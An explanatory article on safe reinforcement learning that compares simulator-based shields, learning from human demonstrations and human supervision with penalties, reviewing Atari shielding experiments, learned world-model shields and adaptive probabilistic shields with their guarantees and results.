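# Three Ways to Keep a Reinforcement Learner Safe: Simulators, Human Demonstrations, and Human Supervision with Penalties

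## Why learning by trial and error is dangerous, and three ways to prevent harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows and collects a numerical reward, but nobody tells it which action is correct. The method suits tasks whose goal is easy to state but whose solution is hard to write down. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of winning at chess.

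Engineers also use reinforcement learning for robots and self-driving cars, where a mistake can do more harm than losing a game. A program that learns by trial and error will try harmful actions before it learns that they are harmful. To avoid this, it needs another source of knowledge. A model can predict what an action will do, a person can demonstrate the task, or a person can watch the program and stop it.

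### The learning loop

The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that the agent gets more reward.

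The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states, *S*;
- a set of actions, *A*;
- transition probabilities, *P(s′ | s, a)*: how likely each next state *s′* is after action *a* in state *s*;
- a reward function, *R(s, a)*;
- a discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum of its rewards, the return:

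*G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …*

With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

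Suppose a robot searches for cans on a low battery. It collects two cans on average when it succeeds, but one time in ten the battery goes flat, which carries a penalty of 3. Waiting brings in one can. The expected immediate reward for searching is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, against 1 for waiting. An agent that looks one step ahead will search, and someone will have to fetch it about one time in ten. That is acceptable for a can collector. But the penalty only lowers the expected reward for searching, so an agent will still risk a flat battery whenever the gain is large enough.

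### Why the agent has to make the mistake first

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a reinforcement learner as initially knowing which states and actions exist, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards. The can collector, for example, does not start out knowing that searching on a low battery can strand it.

Model-based methods give the agent a model of the environment, or have it learn one, and use the model to work out the consequences of an action in advance. Model-free methods do without. Q-learning, a classic model-free method, keeps one number *Q(s, a)* for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the return that follows. After each step it corrects the number for the action just taken:

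*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]*

Here *r* is the reward received, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the next state, and *α* is a step size, say 0.1. The number for "search on a low battery" stays at its starting value until the robot has searched on a low battery. If all the numbers start at zero, the first rescue moves this one to −0.3, a tenth of the way to −3. An agent that had already learned to value such searches might need several rescues before it stopped.

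Modern agents replace the table with a neural network, which applies what it learns about one action to similar ones. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Trial without Error* that a model-free agent without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one and learned from the bad result.

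Ordinary exploration methods do not help prevent harm. Under the common "epsilon-greedy" rule, the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but occasionally takes a random one. Other rules treat every untried action as promising. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as blind to risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) says more purposeful exploration could be even worse, because a bad plan followed consistently can do more harm than scattered random moves.

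In principle, an agent with a model of the world could avoid this danger. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn how the world works by exploring its safe regions and then infer which actions would be catastrophic, much as chemists know to avoid certain substances to which no human has ever been exposed. This works only if the model is right about places the agent has never visited.

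### What counts as harm, and when

A learner must be allowed some bad actions, or it could not learn. Saunders and colleagues therefore separate sub-optimal actions from catastrophic ones, and count only the catastrophic ones as unsafe. A catastrophic action is one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a learning car may drive too slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The definition contains no formula and leaves the overseer to decide which actions are catastrophic.

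Safe exploration means trying new actions without taking unsafe ones. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A few hand-written rules are often enough. For example, a robot helicopter can have a routine that overrides its policy and gains height whenever it is too close to the ground. Such rules work when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

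It also matters when the agent has to be safe. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", but safety during learning and safety during deployment are different requirements. In a standard classroom exercise, an agent must cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and one move in ten is random. Q-learning settles on the shortest path, right along the edge, and keeps falling off while it explores. A related method called Sarsa, which takes its own random moves into account, learns a longer path further from the edge. Sarsa's path is better while the agent still makes random moves, but the shorter path is better once they stop.

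Many established methods focus mainly on the final policy. Lagrangian methods, for instance, add an adjustable penalty for constraint violations. *ProSh* (2025) notes that they can converge toward a safe policy but give no formal guarantee, either during training or for the final policy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three goals (a final policy that meets a safety threshold, a high reward, and few violations during training) and explains that they can conflict because a cautious learner may never find a faster or safer route. If the transition probabilities are not known beforehand, some violations may be unavoidable.

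### Three sources of knowledge

What most clearly distinguishes the three approaches is what somebody has to provide before learning starts.

The first way needs a model of the environment. This may be a neural network trained on recorded experience or a simulator, which is a program that takes a state and an action, returns the next state, and can be reset by engineers at will. Amodei and colleagues describe several uses for such a model. The agent can explore dangerous actions in simulation and act conservatively in the real world. It can also explore freely within a region known to be safe, using the model to predict whether an action would take it outside. Or it can take only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. For example, a helicopter may dive as long as that policy could still pull it out.

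The second way is to have the agent learn from recorded human behaviour. A person does the task, and the agent learns a policy from the recording. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning on pairs of situation and action. This largely removes the early phase of exploration, when the agent knows little about the task. Amodei and colleagues add that if the agent needs to learn more, the demonstrated policy can serve as a baseline from which it strays only a little.

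The third way needs a person who watches the agent learn and can block, replace or penalise its actions. García and Fernández group such methods under "teacher advice" and note that the teacher need not be an expert in the task and may even be a simple controller. For example, recognising that a car is about to leave the road takes less skill than driving it well.

Some researchers instead try to make an agent safer by changing what it maximises, for example from the average return to the worst-case return. Such methods make the agent more cautious, but they do not by themselves identify which untried actions are dangerous.

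### Training in a simulator, checking in a simulator, penalising

Discussions of safe learning often run together three techniques that act at different moments.

Training in a simulator lets the agent make mistakes without causing harm. For example, an agent can crash a thousand simulated cars before engineers transfer the finished policy to a real one. After the transfer, no safeguard checks the policy's actions, so any difference between the simulator and reality can cause an accident.

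A simulator can be used to check each action while the agent is running. When the agent proposes an action, a program called a shield runs the simulator forward from the current state and substitutes another action if the proposed one leads to an unsafe state. The agent can have been trained by any method. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021), for example, added shields to trained game-playing agents without retraining them. A shield needs a simulator that is available whenever the agent chooses an action and fast enough to finish the check before the agent must act.

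Penalising changes only the reward. The agent receives a large negative number for choosing an unsafe action and may then choose it less often. Unless something also blocks the action, the harm happens before the agent receives the penalty. Saunders and colleagues combine blocking with penalties. When the agent proposes an unsafe action *a*, the supervisor sends a safe action *a\** to the environment instead and returns a penalty *r\** to the agent, which learns as if it had taken the unsafe action. In their Atari experiments, agents that received penalties without blocking kept taking unsafe actions throughout training.

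### The case for a watching person

Saunders and colleagues chose their scheme by ruling out the alternatives. They argued that simulation would need advances both in simulators and in transferring what an agent learns there to the real world. People are the hardest thing to simulate because they change their behaviour in response to the machine, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

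They objected to imitation because any deviation from the person's behavior can produce an unsafe action, and because an agent that then improves by reinforcement learning is again exposed to the dangers of trial and error. They still thought demonstrations were valuable as a safe starting point for an agent under supervision. They concluded that, at the time, having a human ready to intervene was the only way to prevent every catastrophe in model-free learning.

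This conclusion applies only to agents without a model, and its standard is zero catastrophes. A method that cuts accidents by nine tenths fails that standard but may still be well worth having. Supervision also requires an environment that runs slowly enough for a person to react, and a person who keeps watching. Amodei and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that an agent may explore too much or too fast for anyone to judge each action. The agent would then have to recognise which of its actions are risky enough to refer to a human, and it would need something safe to do while it waits for the answer.

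### The usual charges, and six questions

Each approach has a reputation for failing. Critics of simulators say they require a model that nobody has. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) observe in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* that safety in both training and deployment typically requires a simulator and an explicit specification of unsafe behaviour, and that many real tasks lack one or the other.

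Critics say that agents trained by imitation fail in situations the demonstrator never met and cannot do better than the demonstrator. The second criticism is plausible for an agent that only copies, but much less obvious for one that keeps learning afterwards. An agent that keeps learning, however, loses some of the safety that made copying attractive.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, write that human oversight during training takes a great deal of labour and is very difficult to scale up. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching an agent through 100 million frames of a game would take at least a year of human work. Training a neural network classifier on the supervisor's decisions and letting it take over would reduce this work, but the safety rule would then be stored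 in the network's weights, where no one can read it.

These are claims about what happens in practice, and experiments can test them. Six questions make the results comparable.

1. **What must the designers supply beforehand?** This may be a simulator, a set of recordings, a supervisor or a written definition of what is unsafe. Many methods need more than one of these.
2. **How much harm occurs during learning?** A safe final policy does not answer this. The figure to look for is the number of unsafe actions that reached the environment, including those from the first hours.
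3. **What happens in new situations?** Models, imitators and classifiers all learn from a limited set of cases, and an agent that improves will reach states that were not among them.
4. **Can the agent surpass the human?** The comparison is with the person who demonstrated or supervised, on the task itself.
5. **How many human hours does the method take?** Recording, watching, labelling and correcting all count, and so does the work of writing safety rules.
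6. **Can people read the safety rule?** A line of code that forbids a state is open to inspection. With a trained classifier, an inspector can only try cases and see which ones it blocks.

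## Checking actions in an exact simulator: Atari games

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, suit the simulator approach unusually well because an exact model of them already exists. This model is an emulator, a program that reproduces the console and runs the original game. It can save its state, play ahead, and then return to the saved state. A safety check that uses the emulator makes no prediction errors, as long as nobody adds randomness to the game. Any remaining failures must have other causes, such as the safety rules or how far ahead the check runs.

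### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. The shield needs a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this never happens" or "once open, the valve stays open for three seconds". The model only has to cover what the rule depends on.

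A program computes the shield from these two inputs before learning starts. The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment does.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and sometimes nothing flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres before it can be closed again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a limit that follows from the rule and the model together.

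Engineers can place a shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces any unsafe choice. The second placement also works for an agent that has finished training. If the agent ranks its actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Engineers may also penalize unsafe proposals, but the agent may still make them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

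These shields protected the agent while it was learning. In a simulated driving task, an ordinary learner was still crashing at the end of the experiment, while a shielded learner never crashed and improved faster. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on one Atari game, *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine and picks up divers. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out and was not allowed to surface early without divers. The shield enforced both rules and left the agent's performance unchanged. The shield needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers, but someone had to work out how these quantities relate to safety. Doing this for dozens of games would be a lot of work.

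### Playing ahead instead of building a model

Giacobbe and Kroening avoided this work by using the emulator itself. Their "bounded-prescience shield" plays the game forward from the current state for a fixed number of steps, *H*, which is the look-ahead bound. At each step of the real game, the procedure is as follows:

1. Save the state of the emulator.
2. Play ahead *H* steps, starting with the agent's preferred action, and check every state on the way against the safety rule.
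3. If a state is unsafe, go back and try another path.
4. Take the action the agent ranks highest among those that begin at least one safe path of *H* steps.
5. If no action begins a safe path, take the agent's original choice.

One safe path is enough because the games are deterministic once they have started. The same moves from the same state always give the same result, so the agent can follow the path the shield found. In *Freeway*, where the player walks a bird across a busy road, the shield blocks "up" when that move would put the bird in front of a car. Giacobbe and Kroening compare the method to a basic chess computer, which tries every combination of moves up to some depth before it plays.

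The shield does not learn from examples, so distribution shift does not affect it. It works as well in states the agent has never visited as in familiar ones.

### An audit of trained agents

Before adding any shields, Giacobbe and Kroening measured how safe trained agents already were. They wrote 43 safety properties by hand. Their paper gives the number of games as 30 in one place and 31 in another. Each property is code that labels a game state safe or unsafe. The simplest check whether the player has just lost a life. Others use the score. In *Boxing*, for example, a player who has taken 100 hits is knocked out. The rest check for pixels of a certain colour in a certain place, or track objects on the screen.

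They tested seven agents trained with the well-known algorithms DQN (2015), A3C (2016), and Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow (all 2018). They varied the start of each game by making the agent wait a different number of steps before it could act, which gave 30 starting states. Because both the games and the agents were deterministic, each starting state led to only one possible run. The 30 runs therefore covered everything that could happen in this set-up, and an agent passed only if all 30 were safe.

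Testing 43 properties on seven agents gives 301 analyses, and 72 of them passed, or about 24%. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties were satisfied by all the agents. Most results were all or nothing: an agent usually kept a property in all 30 runs or in none of them. (The conference version of the paper counts slightly differently, with 42 properties, 31 games and six agents.)

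These numbers overstate how dangerous the agents were. Giacobbe and Kroening call their choice of properties highly subjective, and some of the properties require nearly perfect play. One *Bowling* property counts every failure to score a strike as unsafe. Under the stricter definition of Saunders and colleagues, many of these violations would count only as poor play.

The failures on easy properties are more worrying. The paper calls a property "shallow" if the agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently within the last ten frames, a fraction of a second. In *Assault*, a player who fires too many shots in a short time overheats the gun and loses a life. A bar on the screen shows the heat, and the player only has to stop firing to prevent this. Every agent let the gun overheat, yet some agents satisfied properties that people find hard, such as never losing a life in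 a particular game.

The violations probably occurred because the agents were trained to maximise their average score, which an occasional accident barely lowers. Agents with higher scores did tend to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69. But average scores rose only marginally when the researchers later added shields, so the agents had little to gain from avoiding violations themselves. The counts cover agents from 2015 to 2018 and don't show how often newer ones fail, but any agent trained only for its average score has the same weak incentive to avoid accidents.

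### What five steps of look-ahead fixed

Giacobbe and Kroening added shields with a bound of *H* = 5 steps to a DQN agent and an IQN agent. Both agents then satisfied all the shallow properties in all 30 runs. A bound of three steps was enough for the simple properties. The shields also eliminated the remaining violations of some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs.

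Many other properties did not improve at all. DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, both with and without the shield's five-step lookahead. For IQN, the number was 21.

*Assault* and *Bowling* illustrate the difference. In *Assault*, the agent can prevent overheating in the last frame before it happens, so a short look-ahead is enough. In *Bowling*, one property labels it unsafe to miss all the pins, but the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames earlier. A shield with *H* = 5 detects the problem when the ball is almost at the end of the lane. By then every remaining path leads to a miss, so the shield cannot improve on the agent's own choice.

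All six agents in the conference version had learned to hit at least some pins, because an agent that always misses scores nothing. Training for the score solved this problem, which the shield could not, but it had not prevented overheating, which the shield did. The delay between the mistake and the harm limits the shield, and a serious accident is no harder to prevent than a trivial one if the delay is the same.

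### The cost of looking further ahead

The obvious remedy is a larger bound, but the cost grows exponentially. With *n* actions available at each step, there are up to *n^H* paths of length *H*. An Atari agent can choose among as many as 18 actions:

| Look-ahead bound *H* | Paths in the worst case | Steps to simulate if the agent's own path is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 3 |
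| 5 | about 1.9 million | 5 |
| 10 | about 3.6 trillion | 10 |

The shield may have to repeat this search every time the agent acts. At *H* = 100, which would still be too short for *Bowling*, the number of paths has 126 digits.

The search usually takes far less computation than you would expect from the middle column. The shield first follows the agent's own plan in the simulator, and if it finds no violation, it can stop without trying any alternatives. This is usually what happens, because unsafe states are fairly rare. When the shield does find a violation, it needs to find only one safe path, and it stores the unsafe ones so that it doesn't search them again at the next step.

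Giacobbe and Kroening therefore describe the overhead as minimal compared with retraining an agent. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as substantial even at *H* = 5. Both descriptions are fair, since the first concerns the usual case and the second the worst case. But the worst case arises when most paths lead to harm, so the shield is slowest when the agent is in the most danger. That delay is a problem for a moving car, which, unlike an emulator, can't be paused until the search finishes.

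### What the guarantee covers

The shield formally guarantees a property called bounded safety. In every state, the shielded agent takes an action that begins a safe path of *H* steps, if such a path exists. If none exists, any action satisfies the definition, so the agent can lose a life without breaking the guarantee.

A safe path of five steps may also lead into a state from which no safe path continues. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot in a room that contains two vats of acid. Looking two squares ahead, the robot avoids the first vat, but then steps onto a conveyor belt that looks harmless for the next two squares and carries it into the second. The water-tank shield avoids this problem by computing in advance every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, but this requires a model small enough for the calculation.

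The guarantee also depends on an exact simulator that can be reset. Atari researchers often add randomness to the games. With "sticky actions", for example, the game repeats the agent's previous action about a quarter of the time instead of the one it just chose. Finding one safe path would then guarantee much less, because the agent might not be able to follow it. Outside games, engineers rarely have a simulator that matches reality exactly, so the next-best option is a shield that uses a learned model.

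Even with an exact simulator, the shield will let the agent enter an unsafe state if the labels miss it. Giacobbe and Kroening could not easily interpret the console's memory, so they based the labels on lives, scores and images. They report that the image-based labels took by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

The rules are at least easy to inspect, because people wrote them. The public code repository, *bounded-prescience*, lists each property with a short description such as "Running out of fuel" for *Gravitar* or "Being hit by car" for *Freeway*. A reader can disagree with a rule, or notice that one is missing, without knowing anything about neural networks. Checking that the code detects the right pixels takes more effort, but a programmer can do it. The repository also includes a script that lets people play a game and see when they violate a property.

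In the experiments, the shield protected agents only after training. During training, the agents could lose lives and overheat their guns without restriction. This does no harm in a game, but the results therefore do not show how to make trial and error safe. The shield could in principle also run during training, but it would have to run a search at every one of the many millions of steps that an Atari agent needs to learn.

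### Other shields that use exact models

Two years before the bounded-prescience shield, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) introduced a less computationally demanding way to stay safe beyond a fixed number of steps. It adds a backup policy, a simple controller used only to keep the system safe, for example by braking a car to a halt. Before each action, the shield simulates the action and then the backup policy for *N* steps. It allows the action only if the backup policy would still bring the system to a safe resting state.

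If the check fails, the backup policy takes over, and the previous check has confirmed that it can succeed from the current state. As long as the agent starts in a state from which it can recover, it always remains in one, so its safety is not limited to *N* steps. Each check needs one simulated run instead of a tree of possible paths. However, somebody has to supply a working backup policy, which is harder in many Atari games, where enemies keep attacking a player who stands still.

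Braking is safe but does not get a car to its destination. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a planner that can find alternatives, such as steering around the obstacle. The planner searches a few steps ahead for actions that earn a high reward and from which the backup policy could still recover. It uses the agent's value estimates to predict the reward after those steps. If the planner finds no such actions, the backup policy takes over as before.

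The computation needed for this planning still grows exponentially with its depth. Planning only a few steps ahead reduces the agent's reward but not its safety, which the backup policy guarantees. On 13 benchmark tasks, the new method triggered the shield 76% less often than the earlier version and earned 29% higher returns. The method also works during training, when the agent receives a large penalty each time it proposes an action that fails the check. The safety guarantee assumes that the simulator predicts the next state exactly.

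For very small environments, a shield can account for the whole future. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that removes unsafe actions from the agent's options at every step of training. In one test, an agent crosses a slippery grid next to lava. The designers set the acceptable risk of falling in at 1% or 0.1%, which determines how far from the lava the agent must stay. In another test, the agent must avoid an opponent. The shield guards against the opponent's worst possible move, so the agent is free to learn the route to its goal.

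Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extended shields to handle observations that arrive late, as they do from real sensors, and tested shields in driving simulators. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a shield that intervenes if it finds a danger within the next *N* steps and then picks the action that does best in simulation. The shield's model can be a simulation engine or one that the agent learned during training.

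## Checking actions with a learned or incomplete model

Without an exact simulator, engineers may still have records of what followed earlier actions, or they may know what can happen but not how likely it is. A shield that relies on such knowledge can mistakenly block a safe action, which reduces reward, or let an unsafe one through (a false negative).

### A shield with a learned world model

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduces latent shielding, which replaces the simulator with a world model, a neural network trained on the agent's experience to predict what follows an action. The network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.

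The approximate model-based shielding of Goodall and Belardinelli builds on this idea. Their agent learns all of the following parts during training:

- a world model, taken from an existing agent called DreamerV3;
- a cost predictor, which estimates whether a predicted state is unsafe (its target is 0 for a safe state and a fixed number *C* for an unsafe one);
- a task policy, which pursues the reward;
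- a backup policy, which ignores the reward and only tries to keep the cost low;
- two safety critics, networks that estimate the future cost from a given state if the task policy stays in control.

The designers still have to define what is unsafe, even though they do not have to supply a model. During training, the agent needs a label for every state it visits. For their Atari experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli reused the hand-written labels from *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*.

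When the task policy proposes an action, the shield works as follows:

1. Simulate 512 futures of 15 steps each. Every future starts with the proposed action and continues with the task policy.
2. Add up the predicted costs in each future, with a discount for later ones, and add the critics' estimate of the cost after step 15.
3. Count a future as safe if its total cost is below *γ^(T−1) C*, where *T* = 30.
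4. Allow the action if at least 99% of the futures are safe. Otherwise, let the backup policy choose.

The threshold in step 3 follows from the discount. A violation at step *t* adds *γ^(t−1) C* to the total, so any violation within 30 steps (about two seconds of play) brings the total to at least the threshold.

The critics let the shield account for dangers beyond the simulated steps. In the earlier example of the conveyor belt leading to a vat of acid, a critic can learn to assign a high cost to the belt itself, so the agent can avoid it without simulating the whole ride. The shield uses the lower of the two critics' estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate the cost, which would make the shield too cautious.

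The exact Atari shield searched all possible paths for a safe one. The approximate shield estimates how likely the agent's own plan is to lead to an unsafe outcome. This estimate takes 512 × 15 = 7,680 predicted steps, however many actions the game has. The approximate shield also suits games with randomness.

However, the shield does not check the backup policy's actions. If it rejects the task policy's action, the agent takes the backup policy's action instead, and early on the backup policy has had as little training as the rest of the agent. Goodall and Belardinelli note that engineers can use a ready-made backup policy where one exists.

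A learned shield is also harder to inspect than a hand-written rule. But He et al. point out that when their shield overrides an action, engineers can turn the predicted futures back into images to see which accident the override was meant to prevent.

### What the bound guarantees

Goodall and Belardinelli give a probabilistic bound on the shield's estimate of *μ*, the true probability that the agent stays safe for the next *n* steps if it follows the task policy. The estimate, *μ̃*, is the share of simulated futures that stay safe. The shield should allow an action only if *μ* is at least 1 − *Δ*, where *Δ* is the acceptable risk.

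The theorem states that

*|μ̃ − μ| ≤ ε* with probability at least *1 − δ*,

provided that the shield simulates enough futures,

*m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)*,

and that the model is accurate enough,

*α ≤ ε/n*.

Here *α* is the model's largest single-step error, measured by total variation distance, which is the biggest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any event. With a sufficiently accurate model and enough simulated futures, the shield will usually estimate the risk to within *ε*. To allow for this error, the shield requires *μ̃ ≥ 1 − Δ + ε*.

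In the experiments, *Δ* was 0.1 and *ε* was 0.09, which gives the 99% in step 4. So even if all the assumptions hold, the shield may allow an action with a 10% risk of a violation within the next 30 steps. With 512 futures, the formula gives a *δ* of about 0.25, so the estimate could be off by more than 0.09 in up to a quarter of checks, or about an eighth if only overestimates of safety count. The actual error rate may be much lower than these worst-case figures.

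The accuracy condition is the most demanding. With *ε* = 0.09 and *n* = 30, the model may be off by at most 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, at each step in every state, including states the agent has never visited. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety. Even this weaker condition is hard to verify for a neural network that predicts Atari games.

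### How small errors add up

A model that predicts individual steps accurately can still be unreliable over many steps. If it predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 15 steps in a row right is 0.99^15, or about 86%. For 30 steps, it is about 74%.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove a similar result that does not require independent errors. If the model is off by at most *α* at each step, its prediction for step *t* is off by at most *αt*. So an error of 1% per step can grow to 15% after 15 steps.

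Some wrong predictions don't affect safety. For example, a model may get the position of a distant car wrong and still correctly predict that the agent will not hit anything. But errors tend to compound because the model bases each prediction on the one before it, so the shield stops simulating after 15 steps and relies on the critics for the rest. The critics learn from futures simulated by the same world model, so its errors can also make the critics wrong.

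### Results in five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli trained DreamerV3 with and without their shield on five games, for 10 million steps each. The games used sticky actions, so they were not deterministic. The shield ran throughout training, and the table counts every violation from the first step:

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
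|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% | 24 | 24 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game without noticeably lowering the best score in any. It also did better than a version of DreamerV3 with an adjustable penalty for violations. That version committed more violations than the plain agent in *Enduro* and *Kung-Fu Master*.

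Still, the shielded agents committed more than 10,000 violations in every game. In *Enduro*, a racing game in which the agent must not crash, two older agents without a shield (IQN and Rainbow) crashed less often than the shielded one. Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain this.

Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may have had a large effect, particularly on the scores. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) tested an earlier version of the method with the older DreamerV2. In that test, the shield cut violations in *Seaquest* from 15,697 to 4,889 but lowered the best score from 11,400 to 7,040. In the later experiment, the best score in the same game was thirty times higher with the shield than without it. The two versions used different world models and slightly different safety rules, but such a large difference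 is a reason not to rely on either score. The fall in violations is more believable because it appeared in all seven comparisons.

### When the outcomes are known but not the odds

Engineers often have knowledge that an untrained neural network lacks. For example, an agent may control an aircraft that has to keep its vertical distance from another plane. The other plane may climb, descend or stay level, and the agent's aircraft occasionally fails to follow an instruction. Engineers can list these possibilities without knowing how likely each one is.

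In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Astrid Horn Brorholt and colleagues study an agent that knows every state that can follow each action, but not the probabilities. Probabilistic shields, which allow a limited amount of risk, go back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018). These shields normally require the probabilities in advance. Brorholt and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities while the agent learns and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes.

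The method estimates each probability as an interval. In one test environment, for example, an ant must walk around a predator and sometimes slips towards it. Suppose the interval for the probability of slipping starts at 10% to 90%, and the ant then slips in 18 of 90 attempts. The method gives the starting interval the weight of a few observations, say 10. The new lower end is (10 × 0.1 + 18) / 100 = 19%, and the upper end is (10 × 0.9 + 18) / 100 = 27%. More attempts narrow the interval further.

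This simple update has no statistical guarantee. Another method in the paper produces intervals that contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 90%, but it needs more data to make them as narrow as the simple update's intervals.

The shield uses the estimates to calculate *P(s, a)*, the probability that the agent can stay safe for the next *h* steps if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as safely as possible. It has two rules:

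- Allow every action with *P(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ*, where *θ* is the acceptable risk.
- If there is no such action, allow those whose *P(s, a)* is within *κ* of the best available.

The default settings were *θ* = 5%, *κ* = 1% and *h* = 100. The second rule ensures that the agent always has an action available, but it can let the agent exceed the risk limit. The shield also applies the limit to each step separately and does not count risks the agent has already taken, so many small risks can add up to a large one.

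Because the probabilities are intervals, the risk of an action is also an interval. Suppose the risk of reaching an unsafe state is between 10% and 30%, and the application allows at most 20%. A *robust* shield uses the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the best case, 10%, and allows it. Designers have to decide whether they would rather block some actions that are within the limit or allow some that exceed it.

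### Violations during and after training

Brorholt and colleagues compared their robust, adaptive shield with an unshielded agent and with an "oracle" shield that had the true probabilities. They used five small environments, the largest with 2,000 states, and repeated each run 100 times. In most environments, their shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, even though it received a penalty for each violation.

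After training, the difference was clearest in an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The unshielded agent crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it crashed in about 4%, close to the oracle's 4.5%. But because the adaptive shield doesn't know the probabilities, the agent's average reward was only 8.3, compared with 19.9 with the oracle.

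As in *Bowling*, look-ahead mattered in another environment, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a delayed risk. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the rewarding road and reached an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes. With 100 steps, it took the safe road every time.

The robust shield did not always make the agent safer. In the aircraft environment, the final policy was still unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. The agent had found a tolerable route early on and followed it often, so the intervals along it narrowed. The shield then rated the familiar route safer than unexplored ones, even where a better one may have existed.

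### Collecting data about danger

A learned shield is trained on data about dangerous situations, which the agent usually collects by entering them. If the shield is active from the start, it may block actions that would improve the model, but if it is off at first, the agent has no protection when it is least experienced.

He and colleagues started training with the shield off because they reasoned that an untrained classifier might label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring at all. In their grid world, the shield was inactive for the first 10 episodes, then came on gradually until it was always active after episode 30. They call the agent's visits to unsafe states during training "a necessary sacrifice".

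When the grid had a new layout in each episode, the latent shield, which relies on a learned model, gave almost no protection during training but prevented most violations afterwards. The agent with the latent shield committed 14,018 violations during training, compared with 15,309 without a shield, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. After training, the shielded agent committed 4.5 violations per episode and the unshielded one 33.7. A shield with an exact simulator prevented every violation both during and after training. On a grid that never changed, the latent shield reduced violations during training by 45%.

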